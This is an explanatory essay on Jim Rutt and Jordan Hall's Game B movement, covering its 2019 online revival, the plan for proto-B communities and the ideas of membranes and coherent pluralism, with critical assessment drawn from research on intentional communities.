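# The Game B revival from 2019: Jim Rutt's online community and the idea of proto-B communities

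## What Game B is and how it returned in 2019

Game B is its supporters' name for a cooperative and lasting civilisation that would succeed the present one, and also for the effort to reach it. They call present civilisation Game A and expect competition to drive it to destroy itself. A small group that met in Virginia worked on the idea from about 2013, then fell out and dispersed. The name came back on social media a few years later, and in 2019 an online community grew up around Jim Rutt, who remained its leading figure until his death in May 2026.

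Rutt was a technology executive who led the publisher Thomson onto the internet and ran Network Solutions, which was sold for $15 billion in 2000, according to Life Itself's podcast profile *Jim Rutt*. Lifeboat Foundation's *Jim Rutt* notes that Network Solutions operated the .com, .net and .org domains. He then joined the Santa Fe Institute, which researches complexity science, the study of how simple parts give rise to complex wholes, and chaired it from 2009 to 2012. Jordan Hall, an entrepreneur and technology investor, was a trustee there and later co-founded Neurohacker Collective, which sells supplements meant to improve thinking. In Denizen's joint interview *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt recalled that the two discovered how alike their views were during a conversation of three or four hours around 2008.

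### Why Game A is supposed to end

The Game B Wiki, a reference site that supporters write, defines Game A as the world's current civilisation. Hall's definition is narrower. In the *Transcript of Episode 8* of Rutt's podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, Hall starts in prehistory with bands of hunter-gatherers, which rarely grew beyond about 150 people. That figure is the Dunbar number, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of the largest group that personal acquaintance can hold together.

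Hall used the prisoner's dilemma to explain to Denizen why cheats do badly in a group that small. In the game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so betrayal is rational in a single round, even though both would do better if both cooperated. Over many rounds with the same partner, players do better by cooperating and answering betrayal with betrayal. Members of a band play round after round with one another, while strangers in a city are much closer to playing once.

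Eventually people filled the habitable land, and groups could no longer settle their quarrels by moving away. Hall describes Game A as the set of techniques that some groups then found for living at a larger scale. They still had to get a living from nature, but they also had to survive or defeat rival groups and restrain cheats in a population too large for everyone to know everyone. They relied largely on formal roles, which let strangers deal with each other, as a customer and a server do at McDonald's. Large societies beat bands, so their neighbours had to flee, submit or copy them. Rutt added that farming societies could not return peacefully to foraging, because their populations soon became too dense for foraging to feed.

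Hall considers these societies fragile. He borrows a distinction from the management thinker Dave Snowden between complicated things, such as a Boeing 777, which someone could in principle take apart and reassemble, and complex things, such as a hummingbird, which nobody could. Laws and offices are complicated, but people are complex and keep finding ways round the rules. Officials add more rules, which leave new gaps for families or factions to exploit, until the society breaks up. Hall and Rutt see this pattern in the late Roman Republic and in the Chinese dynasties, where decay set in after three or four generations.

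Hall warned listeners that the account was rough and probably wrong in many places. Farming, hierarchy and war outlasted the collapses in Rome and China that Hall uses as examples, so Hall needs to explain why the next collapse would be different before concluding that Game A as a whole must end.

Hall's reason, as he explained on The Jim Rutt Show in November 2019, is technology. He argued that competition rewards whoever develops more powerful tools, and that some of that power is always power to destroy. Until 1945 rivals could fight without endangering the species. Since then the means of mass harm have become stronger and easier to get, and Hall expected gene editing to give large criminal organisations abilities that only the United States and the Soviet Union once had. Societies have also become easier to break. Losing a power grid would hardly have mattered 150 years ago but would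 now be a catastrophe. Everyone may see the danger and still carry on, because anyone who stops alone loses to those who continue.

Hall and Rutt used artificial intelligence as their example. Hall said that researchers at companies such as Google knew they were in an arms race and that it made them reckless, but feared falling behind. Rutt gave the usual American reasoning that China must not get there first, which he said led people to cut corners on safety.

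Rutt added an ecological limit, arguing that eight billion people at the present average standard of living may already exceed what the planet can support for long. He expected the population to peak at ten or eleven billion, with more and more people approaching Western levels of consumption. Hall regarded this as the same mechanism at a slower speed, since a firm or country that pays to avoid pollution is at a disadvantage against one that does not. Rutt still held this view late in life. In the notes to *EP 332 Worldviews*, he lists among his formative realisations that exponential growth on a finite planet is destructive.

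The weak step in the argument is the claim that rivals cannot restrain themselves. Hall granted that humanity had so far avoided nuclear war, which is an example of bitter competitors showing restraint. He replied that restraint must now grow as fast as destructive power in every field at once, and that nothing in Game A is designed to make that happen. This is a reasonable ground for worry, but it falls well short of showing that Game A is bound to destroy itself, as Hall usually claims.

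### What would take its place

Game B is harder to define, and its founders were content to leave the definition loose. Future Thinkers, a podcast that interviewed Rutt twice, summarised it as a new social operating system for a whole civilisation, in which at least hundreds of millions of people could live. Hall preferred to offer several descriptions and let listeners work out what they had in common. One was the ability to cope with complexity without resorting to complicated systems. Another was a way for strangers working on different parts of the same problem to find and help each other without a manager or contract.

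Hall argued that Game B would displace the much larger Game A by innovating faster. In his view, bonuses and chains of command suit a factory but get in the way of creative work, so a society built around creative collaboration should improve more quickly. He illustrated this with invented numbers. Game A starts with 1,000,000 units of power and adds 100,000 in each period, while Game B starts with 10,000 and grows by 10% in each period. Game B pulls ahead in the 71st period and is more than twelve times as large by the hundredth.

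This comparison assumes that only Game B compounds. Game A's first step, which adds 100,000 to a million, is also growth of 10 per cent. If Game A kept compounding at that rate, Game B would always be a hundredth of its size. That assumption also conflicts with Hall's case against Game A, which was that its technology accelerates.

He added that a society that merely innovated faster would destroy itself sooner, so Game B would have to develop people's wisdom and judgement ahead of their power. Game B would then be holding back while its rival did not, and the arithmetic does not allow for that restraint.

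### The first attempt

Game B began as an aid to a political party. In 2012 Rutt circulated a paper of about 64 pages on society's problems and possible remedies, sending it to Hall first. Rutt recalled on Denizen that eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, that September and decided to found the Emancipation Party, whose programme included a basic income. Rebel Wisdom, a media company that interviewed members in 2019, dates the group to 2013, and Hall's remark in November 2019 that the meetings had taken place about six years earlier fits 2013 better. Hall drew Game B on the office whiteboard as a ramp leading people into the party. Over several meetings, most of the group came to think that Game B mattered more than the party, because no set of laws would change how people lived together, and the party faded away.

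Then they quarrelled over whether to redesign institutions or have people work on themselves first. The community had at most a hundred members, and by Rutt's account they had never discussed how to govern it. When he saw that the factions would not be reconciled, he announced "spore mode", in which members would scatter and take what they had learned with them. The name refers to the spores of ferns and fungi, which can lie in the ground for decades and sprout when conditions are right.

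They left three principles for Game B: it should be non-hierarchical, network-oriented and metastable, meaning able to last a long time while continuing to adapt. Rutt described the first two as architecture and the third as a goal. The non-hierarchical principle matches a thesis he admired in Christopher Boehm's book *Hierarchy in the Forest*, that forager bands nearly everywhere suppressed would-be bosses. By the time of his second interview with Future Thinkers, the list had grown to include decentralisation and the flourishing of human and non-human life.

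### The revival

Talk of Game B picked up again on Twitter and Facebook in 2017 or 2018. Hall partly credited Bret Weinstein, an evolutionary biologist close to the first group, who he thought had mentioned it on Joe Rogan's podcast.

Rutt started his podcast in June 2019. Hall first appeared in an episode that The Jim Rutt Show (2019) dates to 19 August. It ran for an hour and a half and explained to newcomers where Game A came from and why it might fail. His second episode, The Jim Rutt Show's *EP26 Jordan Hall on the Game B Emergence* (2019), followed on 18 November and covered the alternative, including parenting and policing. Its blurb recommended it to anyone wondering what Game B was. The next day, a blogger reprinted the blurb in Integral Postmetaphysical Nonduality's *Jim Rutt interviews Jordan Hall on Game B* (2019) and wondered how the idea compared with related schools of thought.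 No listening figures can be found for either episode.

Listeners could meet others in the Game B group on Facebook, which Rutt had set up in 2014 so that veterans of the first attempt could keep in touch. For years it drew about one post a month. When interest revived, people found the group by searching Facebook for the name. Rutt told Denizen that it grew to several thousand members, with 18 or 20 subgroups on subjects such as parenting, education and building communities, and one in Spanish. This is the only membership figure available for the group, and its year is unknown because the interview is undated.

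Some Twitter users put the hashtag #GameB in their profiles, so a person who liked one of them could search the tag and find the wider conversation. That conversation often led to a shared Google document, where volunteers had collected links to podcasts and essays and newcomers could find a standing online "coffee shop" and meetups. People who preferred threaded debate could use a subreddit, a discussion board on Reddit. No dated figures can be found for the hashtag, the document or the subreddit.

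The wiki was a more orderly starting point for newcomers, with a short introduction and pages sorted by subject. In June 2026 its front page showed 273 pages and 1,638 users, though the user count is a poor measure of how many people still read or wrote there. It listed 74 pages under people and 69 under projects, but only 14 under concepts, so it would have been more useful to visitors as a directory than as a textbook.

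*An Initiation to Game B* is a short animated film about the idea. Its heroine, helped by three stewards, realises that she must find her tribe and turn humanity away from self-destruction by playing a new game. The film's page credits Jake Ruiz as writer, director and animator, and Rutt, Ruiz and the narrative consultant Jeff Gomez as producers. It also directs viewers to a website where they can "find the others". *Archetypes of the Cultural Renaissance*, an interview with Ruiz by Becoming Conscious, calls the film acclaimed, but no dated audience figure can be found.

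### How spontaneous was it?

Hall told Rutt in November 2019 that the revival was more or less spontaneous. He had spoken directly to almost none of the people using the hashtag, and nobody was coordinating them, but they were producing useful things. Rutt took this as a sign that the old principles had been right, since a network without a hierarchy was now forming on its own.

The order of events partly supports them. The talk began a year or more before the podcast, and Hall said that neither he nor Rutt was involved in the wiki. But Rutt owned the Facebook group that people found when they searched, and he directed listeners to the group, the hashtag and the Google document in the same episode where Hall made his claim. According to episode listings from The Jim Rutt Show, he also discussed Game B with Weinstein that month. He introduced the idea to another podcast's audience on Future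 Thinkers, and the episode notes link to his Facebook group. He then helped produce the film.

Hall later gave Denizen a less romantic account. He said that people with a talent for marketing had seen value in the term and promoted it, which spread the name but blurred the idea, and that Rutt, seeing the growth, had chosen to encourage more of it with further Facebook groups and projects. Jonathan Rowson, a writer and frequent guest on the podcast, wrote in an obituary that Game B was by no means entirely Rutt's idea. That seems right about the idea and the beginnings of its return, but from 2019 onwards Rutt was an effective publicist for the revival.

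Most topics on social media spread with nobody in charge, so the fact that Game B did too is weak evidence that its principles work. The first group had also grown without trouble until its members had to make decisions together, which members of a Facebook group seldom have to do. Rutt knew that people complained of too much talk and too little action. He told Denizen that he most valued the new leaders the group brought forward, because theory alone would not get the job done. He also said that the practical work that excited him most was the plan for proto-B communities, where people would try to live by Game B principles together.

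## Proto-B communities: from private preparation to a shared life

Rutt described the route to these communities in *A Journey to GameB*, an essay published on Medium in 2020. Future Thinkers (2020) introduced it as a list of practical steps when they interviewed him that December. He had already discussed the main stages with Hall on The Jim Rutt Show in November 2019.

Two stages come before Game B. In pre-B, the present stage, people prepare on their own or in small projects, but no group yet lives a full Game B life. In proto-B, early communities try to live that life together while still depending on Game A for many things. Rutt thought the full change would take about three generations. In The Futurists' *The F\*%#ing Complex Future!* (2023), he guessed it would be complete around 2060 to 2070.

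### Preparing in Game A

People in pre-B first had to find others who wanted the same thing, which the Facebook groups already made easier. They also had to change their own lives. Rutt wanted them to become more honest and courageous and to stop buying things for status. His example on The Jim Rutt Show was a person who feels incomplete without a BMW, takes a high-pressure job with a 90-minute commute to pay for it, and has no time left for family or friends. He suspected that most people could put their finances in order just by spending less. Hall agreed, because someone who needs less money is freer to leave a job they dislike.

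Hall's own advice was more inward. He had noticed that people eager to start had often never examined their assumptions, and so turned Game B into a version of what they already believed. He wanted them to notice those assumptions, and to notice when their choices went against what they cared about, as when parents give more time to pointless tasks at work than to their children. Rutt objected that a person could find a meaningful life in becoming very good at Game A. Hall agreed that this had been true for long periods, and said it would still be true if Game A had a future. His advice therefore rests partly on the argument that Game A must end.

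Rutt described the remaining work as experimenting with the "piece parts", or ways of handling particular areas of life. He brought a list of 15 to the conversation but had time for only some. On parenting, Hall said that parents should use their greater experience to help children develop their own abilities, and should expect to learn from them too. He rejected the idea that a parent stands over a child as a master does over a student. On work, he recommended finding a vocation, something a person does unusually well, feels drawn to and can offer to others. He acknowledged that people also have to support themselves while they pursue it, but did not explain how. On health, he warned against improving one part of the body at the expense of the rest. A massage therapist had just told him that his exercise routine was making him stronger but wearing him out in other ways.

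Many people who have never heard of Game B would agree with most of this. Hall made a stronger case for starting with parenting. He told Denizen that childless people in their twenties risk little by moving in together, whereas parents who let others help raise their children have so much to lose that they will pay close attention and tolerate little nonsense. The host, Jenny Stefanotti, added that parenting is hard partly because families live alone, often in a different city from the grandparents. Couples cannot solve that by working on themselves, so they eventually need neighbours who have also prepared.

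### Whole without being complete

A proto-B begins when a group believes it has mastered enough of the pieces to try living by them together. Its members choose some pieces and fit them into one set of rules and habits, which Rutt called an integrated operating system. This system covers their life in general, including how they work, raise children and make decisions. Rutt told Denizen that permaculture, a way of farming that imitates natural ecosystems, belonged in Game B, but only as one piece. A proto-B does not supply everything its members need. Rutt said on The Jim Rutt Show that he expected early proto-Bs to rely on Game A for computer chips and hospitals, and perhaps for schools, though he hoped to do better than that.

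Hall used the term more loosely. He said his family was already a proto-B at a very low level, because he and his wife were trying to raise and educate their children in a Game B way. He doubted that 500 people would one day gather and start living this way. He expected people to get better at it until they noticed, with some surprise, that they no longer needed Game A for something important. Such a community may grow like that, but if one household counts as a proto-B, nobody can say whether the plan has been carried out. Rutt's version is easier to check because he had a settlement in mind.

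Rutt described a proto-B community to The Futurists as around 150 people who eat together, share childcare and schooling, and grow half their food on the property. He compared it to an early kibbutz, the collective farm that Jewish settlers developed in Palestine. Rutt thought most people follow the norms of those around them, so to live differently they need neighbours who share their values. His daughter was already worrying about when her three-year-old's best friend would turn up with a smartphone. If the whole community had agreed not to give phones to children, she would not have to be the only parent refusing.

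According to Future Thinkers, Rutt argued in the 2020 interview that future societies must put families with small children at the centre of their design. He was more specific in an episode of The Jim Rutt Show with Alexa Clay, a writer on subcultures who had published an essay about utopian communities. He said he hoped to start a proto-B in rural Virginia for families earning $50,000 to $75,000 a year. One parent might be an assistant manager at Wendy's and the other a Walmart warehouse worker. Another would-be founder wanted a community mostly of technology workers.

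Rutt welcomed differences between communities because he claimed no formula. One proto-B might divide all its income equally, another only part of it and a third none, and people could move to whichever suited them. He thought each community had a moral duty to write up what it learned for the others. Stefanotti, summarising the essay on Denizen, said that some communities would die out while others merged or grew, and that several together could provide things that one could not, such as health insurance. Rutt hoped that some would fail, since evolution works that way. Hall wanted people to come out of a failure wiser and not traumatised, and said he would be keen to recruit someone who had been through two failures.

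Rutt talked of launching three communities within two years. Their members could have learned a good deal, but so few communities would have made a poor experiment. They would have differed in location, income, rules and the kind of people who chose to join, so if one had done well, nobody could have said which difference had helped. Rutt told Clay that the possible combinations outnumbered the stars, and that a design suited to Virginia farmland might not work in Detroit.

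### Why members have to live near each other

Rutt proposed one firm rule, that a proto-B must be a face-to-face community in a particular place. He called it a pruning rule because it ruled out many designs. The rule excluded the scattered online teams that build blockchain software, which Hall had just been praising.

Rutt's reason was conviviality, by which he simply meant the pleasure of other people's company in person. He gave the example of singing silly songs round a campfire, and said it was missing when four people at a restaurant table were all looking at their phones. Hall used the word in a more complex sense, for deliberately shaping rituals, tools and gatherings so that people live well together. He had come across it in *Tools for Conviviality*, a 1970s book by the social critic Ivan Illich.

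He thought conviviality might be Game B's secret weapon because it offered an answer to the ecological problem. Rutt told Denizen that Americans, Canadians and Australians would have to take about 80% less from the earth, and Europeans perhaps 60% less. He warned The Futurists that leaders who offer people only reduced consumption will face riots, as France did with the yellow vest protests. Game B therefore had to make people happier while they consumed less, and Rutt suspected that many would swap a 10,000-square-foot house for a 600-square-foot one if it came with good company.

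On The Jim Rutt Show, Hall supported this with work by Joe Edelman, a member of the original group. Edelman had asked people what they cared about and then had them report repeatedly on how fulfilling various activities had been. As Hall recalled, they found a potluck picnic more fulfilling than either a fancy dinner or an expensive holiday. But preferring a picnic to a restaurant doesn't show that people would willingly give up most of a house. Better evidence comes from intentional communities, where people from different families choose to live together for a shared purpose. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) cites a survey by Grinde and colleagues that found residents of these communities to be among the happiest people anywhere. However, these residents wanted that life and stayed, so their happiness is weak evidence of how a typical suburban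 family would take to it.

Hall thought Rutt's rule was mostly right and suggested two exceptions. The first was for groups that met monthly, quarterly or twice a year, which could build enough trust to work well online in between. He gave his friendship with Rutt as an example, since the two had not met for years but still worked together easily. The second was for cooperation between distant groups, such as one in the Santa Cruz forest and another in southern France.

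The first exception conflicts with the rule. Quarterly meetings may be enough for a software project, but they cannot provide shared meals or weekday childcare, which were much of what Rutt was offering young families. The second hardly conflicts with it, because each group still lives together in its own place, and Rutt said he had been about to make the same point.

### Making a living from Game A

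A community that still needs hospitals and computer chips has to pay for them. Rutt proposed to "parasitize" Game A, meaning to earn money in its markets and spend it on building Game B. He thought the earliest proto-Bs might depend on doing this well.

Rutt wanted the communities to earn their money from ordinary business. Many surviving communities live largely on conferences and spiritual tourism, and he told Clay on The Jim Rutt Show that these might do as a sideline. Clay mentioned New Harmony, which the industrialist Robert Owen established in 1825. It attracted dreamers when it needed farmers and craftsmen, and its most prosperous business was the hotel. Rutt's example of a Game B business was a car repair shop in Staunton.

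He also looked to Game A for capital. Mindplex's *Jim Rutt Explains How Housing Might Work In “Proto B” Communities* (2023) describes his idea of letting early backers invest in proto-B housing through real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pass the income to shareholders. Those backers would presumably want a return, in which case some of the money would leave the communities.

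"Parasitizing" is a misleading word for most of this. A parasite weakens its host, but a customer who pays a proto-B to mend a car gets a working car. Both sides gain from the sale, which is a problem for the claim that Game B would overtake Game A by trading with it.

Rutt expressed that claim in terms of a return, R. Game B would draw resources from Game A and use them to build more of itself, which would let it draw more. He said that if R was greater than one, Game B would eventually become larger than Game A.

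Hall's invented figures, in which only Game B compounds, meet that condition with an R of 1.1. But R would still be 1.1 if Game A also compounded at 10%, and then Game B would never catch up. An R above one therefore guarantees only that Game B grows. To overtake Game A, it has to grow faster, and the smaller the gap between their rates, the longer that takes. If Game A grows by 3% a step, Game B passes it at step 71, as in Hall's version. If Game A grows by 5%, Game B needs 99 steps, and at 9% it needs 505.

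Trade is likely to narrow that gap, since a proto-B that sells something useful helps its customers grow too. Game A's companies could also copy whatever worked, especially if proto-Bs published their methods. Hall would answer that a hierarchical company cannot copy the kind of collaboration that produced the results. He may be right, but he gave no example of a Game B group that had outperformed a company.

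Rutt later described a route that did not require Game B to become the majority. He told The Futurists that simulations of complex systems show tipping points, which in social systems seem to fall between 3% and 15%. If that share of people lived by Game B and were visibly happier, he argued, the rest would follow. He imagined visitors staying in guest rooms at a proto-B and deciding that it was a wonderful place to be a young parent. This is a more plausible way to grow, because a community can attract people faster than it accumulates wealth. It also depends mostly on conviviality, and much less on beating Game A in its own markets.

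### Would they last longer than earlier communities?

Hall wanted to distinguish proto-Bs from every previous intentional community. He recalled a documentary from the 1960s or 1970s about one in Central America that sold coconut furniture or handwoven clothes to pay for outside supplies. Such goods earn little, so the community was always poor and vulnerable to market changes. A proto-B, he said on The Jim Rutt Show, would attract software developers, designers and scientists, who would do better work there than in a company. If the seven people with the best insight into artificial intelligence collaborated in a proto-B, they might become three times as capable and outcompete everyone else. He thought the next wave of disruptive innovations would probably come from Game B experiments.

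The factor of three was a guess. The plan also fits badly with Rutt's. Warehouse workers and car mechanics would not give a proto-B the commercial advantage Hall described, and seven leading researchers would probably have to move their families to satisfy the face-to-face rule. The technology workers' community that one founder wanted comes closest to Hall's idea, but it would leave out the families Rutt most wanted to help.

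Hall was right that the record of earlier communities is discouraging. Most do not outlast their founders' generation. The historian Tim Miller, who keeps a database of 3,000 American communes, found just over 800 that had been active in three or more different decades. Even that figure overstates how long communities last, because it would include a commune that opened in 1969 and closed in 1980. Miller also points out that many of the 800 are student housing cooperatives or religious houses whose residents come and go.

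Miller's explanations are mostly social and have little to do with what communities sell. People enjoy building a community more than maintaining one. Founders grow old, and young people do not want to move in with them. Many people drawn to communal life have their own vision and would rather lead than follow. This last problem might be worse than usual in a proto-B community full of ambitious designers and scientists.

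Practical skill does matter. Rutt's farm in the Appalachians had belonged to a 1970s commune whose members, he told Clay on The Jim Rutt Show, were incompetent at everything from construction to farming. They heated the place with two open fireplaces and refused, on principle, the wood stoves neighbours tried to give them. The commune had clearly failed within ten years. The kibbutz movement avoided this by training recruits for a couple of years on experimental farms in Europe. But both the commune and the kibbutzim needed people who could farm and keep a house warm, a much less demanding requirement than Hall's. Clay had also seen about 50 engineers and inventors with plenty of technical talent run into personal conflicts during six weeks developing low-waste technology in an unheated French castle.

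Researchers have paid more attention to commitment. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter found in 1972, as Rubin and colleagues recount, that communities were more likely to last 25 years if they asked more of their members, such as sharing income, worshipping together or giving up alcohol. Sosis and Bressler later examined 277 communes from 1663 to 1937 and found that survival was most closely tied to demands that are hard to fake, including uniform dress and limited contact with outsiders. *The Success of American Communes* cites similar findings by Hugh Gardner for more recent groups. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a community that is already strong can ask more of people without losing them.

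Life Itself reports that Rutt said a "willing to die" spirit was necessary for Game B values to take root. That is a lot to ask of a couple with small children and jobs at Wendy's and Walmart. Rutt also wanted members to keep up ties with their neighbours. He told Clay that his essay on proto-Bs had suggested members play in local softball leagues, join the volunteer fire department and attend local churches, partly to find recruits. This sounds healthier than isolation, but isolation was one of the practices associated with survival in the older communes. Hall's highly paid professionals would be even harder to keep, since they could leave for a good job whenever life in the community became difficult.

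Most of these findings come from communities that closed long ago, many of them religious. Rubin and colleagues therefore surveyed existing communities and found that the way a community made decisions mattered more to its success than any other factor. They invited more than 1,400 communities and received 215 usable responses, usually from one person answering for the whole community. They also measured success with 13 ratings of the community's decision-making process, which partly built a link between decision-making and success into the study. Communities (2024), a magazine for people in such groups, summarises a survey of nearly 300 communities by the same three researchers. In that survey, communities with stronger commitment were still more cohesive, as were those with more equality and those that had outside help in settling disputes.

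None of this work tests whether communities with better-paid members last longer, so Hall could still be right that money would help. Money would remove one common source of trouble, but the quarrels, the ageing founders and the question of who decides would remain. Hall came close to saying this on Denizen, where he blamed the collapse of many intentional communities on people who cared more about how the place looked in the brochure than about its foundations.

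Rutt was less concerned with how long any one community survived. The Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017) discusses whether short-lived communities should count as failures. By Rutt's standard, a proto-B that closed after five years could still be a success if others learned from it, though families who had moved house and changed schools to join it might disagree.

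Rutt also told Denizen that ecovillages tend to be one-offs, whereas proto-Bs would be built from the start to trade and exchange members with each other, perhaps with a currency of their own. This distinction has more history behind it than Hall's. The Hutterites, one of the most durable communal movements in North America, are a Christian sect that holds property in common, and Miller counts some 50,000 of them in about 500 colonies. But the Hutterites share a religion, and Rutt wanted his communities to differ in their beliefs and customs, so they would need some other way of holding together.

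## Membranes and coherent pluralism: how a community would hold together

Rutt proposed to hold each community together with a boundary he called a membrane. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 065*, a 2022 conversation with the philosopher Alexander Bard, he traced the idea to *Signals and Boundaries* by John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. Rutt wanted these boundaries to be semi-permeable, like membranes in living bodies, letting some things through and stopping others.

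A membrane lets the people inside a community decide what may enter and what may leave, with different rules for each direction, whereas a wall stops everything and an open network lets in anyone. The hashtag #GameB was an open network, because any Twitter user could adopt it and nobody could turn away the marketers who, in Hall's view, blurred its meaning. Rutt imagined a proto-B whose members hand in their smartphones when they join and get them back if they leave. Other proto-Bs might allow phones, just as each Amish or Mennonite community makes its own rules about technology.

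Rutt told Denizen that a community needed rules for the messages and even the "atoms" that cross its membrane. Proto-Bs would also exchange members and money, so each would need at least four sets of rules, for information, goods, people and money. Some could be stricter than others. A community could welcome visitors but refuse advertising, or sell vegetables to anyone while buying very little.

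Bard said that crossing a membrane takes effort in both directions. Requiring effort to enter fits the record of older communes, which tended to last longer when they asked more of their members. But Bard also insisted that people must be free to leave, since a system that nobody can leave is totalitarian. A family that has sold its house and has children in the community's school may find it hard to leave even if it is allowed to.

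Rutt pictured membranes inside other membranes. A hamlet of a few households could keep stricter rules than the proto-B around it, and the proto-B could belong to a network with a few rules of its own. He was still using the idea late in life. The Jim Rutt Show's *Monthly Archives* (2025) list "GameB as a series of membranes" among the topics of an episode with the musician Alex Ebert.

Communities that write their own rules still need some in common if they are to trade or exchange members. Rutt called these shared rules protocols and compared them to TCP/IP, the rules computers use to send data over the internet. He said TCP/IP had beaten several rivals because its designers got it approximately right. The comparison works because computers can use TCP/IP whatever they do with the data, and two proto-Bs could likewise agree on how a family moves between them without agreeing on how to raise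 children. A community could also copy a rule that had worked elsewhere, which is how Bard expected new ways of living to spread. But somebody would have to enforce the protocols between communities. A computer that doesn't use TCP/IP merely fails to connect, whereas a community that ignores a protocol might keep a departing family's savings.

### An invented example

Suppose 150 people in 40 households found a proto-B with four rules:

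- **Admission:** newcomers spend three months as guests and join if two-thirds of the adults agree.
- **Outside jobs:** adults may work elsewhere but give one day a week to the community.
- **Smartphones:** nobody under 16 has one, and adults leave theirs at home during shared meals. One hamlet of six households bans them altogether.
- **Shared funds:** each household earns about $60,000 a year and pays 10% into a common fund, which raises $240,000 a year. Anyone who leaves gets back everything they paid in.

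The refund is meant to keep people free to leave. After three years, six households leave. Each has paid in $18,000, so the community owes them $108,000, but it has spent most of the fund on a kitchen and a workshop and has only $50,000 in the bank. Undecided households now have a reason to leave before the money runs out.

The members had agreed at the start to review every rule once a year and change it by a two-thirds vote. They decide to spread refunds over three years. The departing households now receive a total of $36,000 a year, which the remaining 34 households can cover from the $204,000 they pay in. This saves the fund but makes leaving harder. Another proto-B could copy the revised rule and avoid the crisis.

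Without an agreed procedure, the members would have had to argue about how to decide while arguing about money. The first Game B group, which never discussed governance, got into similar trouble. Under Rutt's principle, the people inside set the membrane, but they still have to work out how.

### Coherence without a cult

Rutt and Hall also wanted a community's members to achieve more together than they could apart. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, Hall called this coherence and said it also requires the group to increase its members' autonomy. He gave the example of a doctor and a farmer, whose training leads them to think differently. Such differences often split people into rival camps, but a coherent group can keep its specialists together and benefit from what each knows.

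Rutt said "coherence" had made him think of a cult, where everybody believes the same thing. Hall's condition about autonomy eased that worry, but it only rules out cults by definition. People in a cult may sincerely feel that it has freed them, so a group cannot prove it is coherent by asking its members. When Rutt later defined coherence on Denizen, he left out autonomy and described people working together very effectively through shared models, vocabulary and values, with trust and emotional openness. That definition is closer to what had first worried him.

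Rutt called his solution coherent pluralism, meaning that a community has to work out where its members must agree and where they should be free to differ. In a conversation with Bard, he applied this to proto-Bs as a group. All of them would agree to live in balance with nature and repair some of the damage done to it, and none would make the return on money its driving force and measure of value. Many would also want to help people fulfil their potential, though he expected some disagreement about that, and almost everything else could vary.

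Coherent pluralism, unlike coherence alone, limits what a community may ask its members to agree on. Communities would still have to debate those limits. For example, Rutt's plan to finance housing through real estate investment trusts would pay investors a return, and communities would have to decide how large a return they could accept.

Joe Edelman, who belonged to the first group and whose research on picnics Hall had cited, offers a way to sort such questions. He now works at the Meaning Alignment Institute, which studies how to make AI, markets and democracies serve what people value. In a 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*), he distinguishes tastes from norms. Nobody minds if a friend prefers vanilla to chocolate, but everyone has to drive on the same side of the road. A community could insist on norms and leave tastes alone.

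Rutt objected that people hold opposite norms on abortion, and that nothing like the risk of a head-on collision forces them to agree. Edelman replied that some people who began by telling a chatbot that abortion is murder gave a very different account of what mattered to them within eight minutes. That might lead to a better conversation, but a community would still have to decide whether its clinic offered abortions.

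### Free riders and predators

Some members will break the rules even if everyone has agreed to them. Rutt quoted the biologist David Sloan Wilson's observation that selfish individuals beat altruists within a group, while altruistic groups beat selfish ones. A community that wants to benefit from altruism therefore has to stop its selfish members from exploiting the altruistic ones.

Hall's approach to justice started from parenting. When a small boy takes his older sister's cookie, a good parent first soothes the hurt feelings, then helps the children understand what happened, and only then considers whether anything needs putting right. Hall wanted a community to treat every injustice the same way, as a sign that something needed attention.

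Rutt liked this but asked about free riders, predators and sociopaths, who in his view will kill a society that fails to deal with them. Hall again used parenting as an analogy. A father restrains a toddler who is hitting people, but calmly and for the child's good as well as everyone else's. Likewise, people facing an irrational man with a gun must disarm him before they can explore what drove him to it. Hall believed that defectors often harm their own long-term interests, and that in a well-made Game B they always would.

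Rutt replied that much more work was needed. He said many attempts at new societies had failed over policing and justice. Some became dictatorships, and others were so nonjudgmental that nobody took out the trash and everybody left. Both men thought people had to judge one another, though Hall preferred the word "discernment".

Hall's answer is good advice about the spirit in which to enforce rules, but it leaves out who would enforce them. A parent is stronger than a toddler and has an accepted right to step in, but no adult in a non-hierarchical community has that standing over another. The gunman is also the easier case, because the emergency justifies force. A member who never does the washing-up creates no emergency, so the community needs someone to hear complaints and a rule about when to act.

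A membrane could help, because a trial stay would expose some free riders before they joined and the community could expel others. But an expelled family would lose its home, neighbours and school all at once. This could lead to the two failures Rutt had described: kind members might hesitate to expel a free rider, and an ambitious leader might use the threat of expulsion to silence critics.

### The hard problem of Game B

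Cheats face less risk once a community outgrows the Dunbar number. Rutt told Denizen that memory sets this limit, and that chimpanzees can keep track of only about 20 others and dogs only seven or eight.

Rutt's experience suggests that a proto-B of 150 people would be far too large for the kind of coherence he had known. He said that he had reached it fairly often with one other person, that it was harder in a group of three or four, and that it was out of reach in a 25-person Zoom meeting.

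Hall called growth beyond the Dunbar number "the hard problem of Game B", after the hard problem of consciousness. He told Rutt on The Jim Rutt Show that the first group had written the problem down but failed to solve it, and that they still lacked "even a vaguely good approach". An ant colony grows large by limiting what each ant can do, and Hall believed Game A had used hierarchy to limit people in a similar way. Under his definition of coherence, Game B would have to add people without diminishing them.

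He suggested that there may be a natural point of stability where a group learns as fast as it can without falling apart. He pictured soap bubbles in a river, some staying in a calm spot while the current carries others away. He then admitted he was not sure he had said anything. Rutt called the words "evocative" but not descriptive. Rutt thought a solution would have to emerge from experiments, and that nobody would know what it was until it arrived.

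Hall added that groups should get better at experimenting. He was about to try a four-way conversation that included Guy Sengstock, who was skilled in Circling, a practice of paying close attention to what is happening between people as they talk. Experiments are a sensible response to a problem nobody understands, but this one would provide little evidence about how thousands of strangers could cooperate.

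Rutt's more practical answer was to keep each community small and connect many of them through protocols. He told Denizen that a community might grow to ten times the Dunbar number but probably no larger. A network of 150 communities, each with 150 people, would have 22,500 members. If 150 such networks joined together, and 150 of those larger groups did the same, the total would be about 506 million, enough for the civilisation of hundreds of millions that Game B was meant to become. Communities that dealt with each other year after year would also have a reason to cooperate, as members of a band do.

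The difficulty is that each group needs someone to act for it at the next level up. At the top, each of the 150 delegates would represent nearly 3.4 million people, almost all of them strangers. Those people would have to trust their delegate because of the delegate's role, which is how Hall said Game A coped with strangers.

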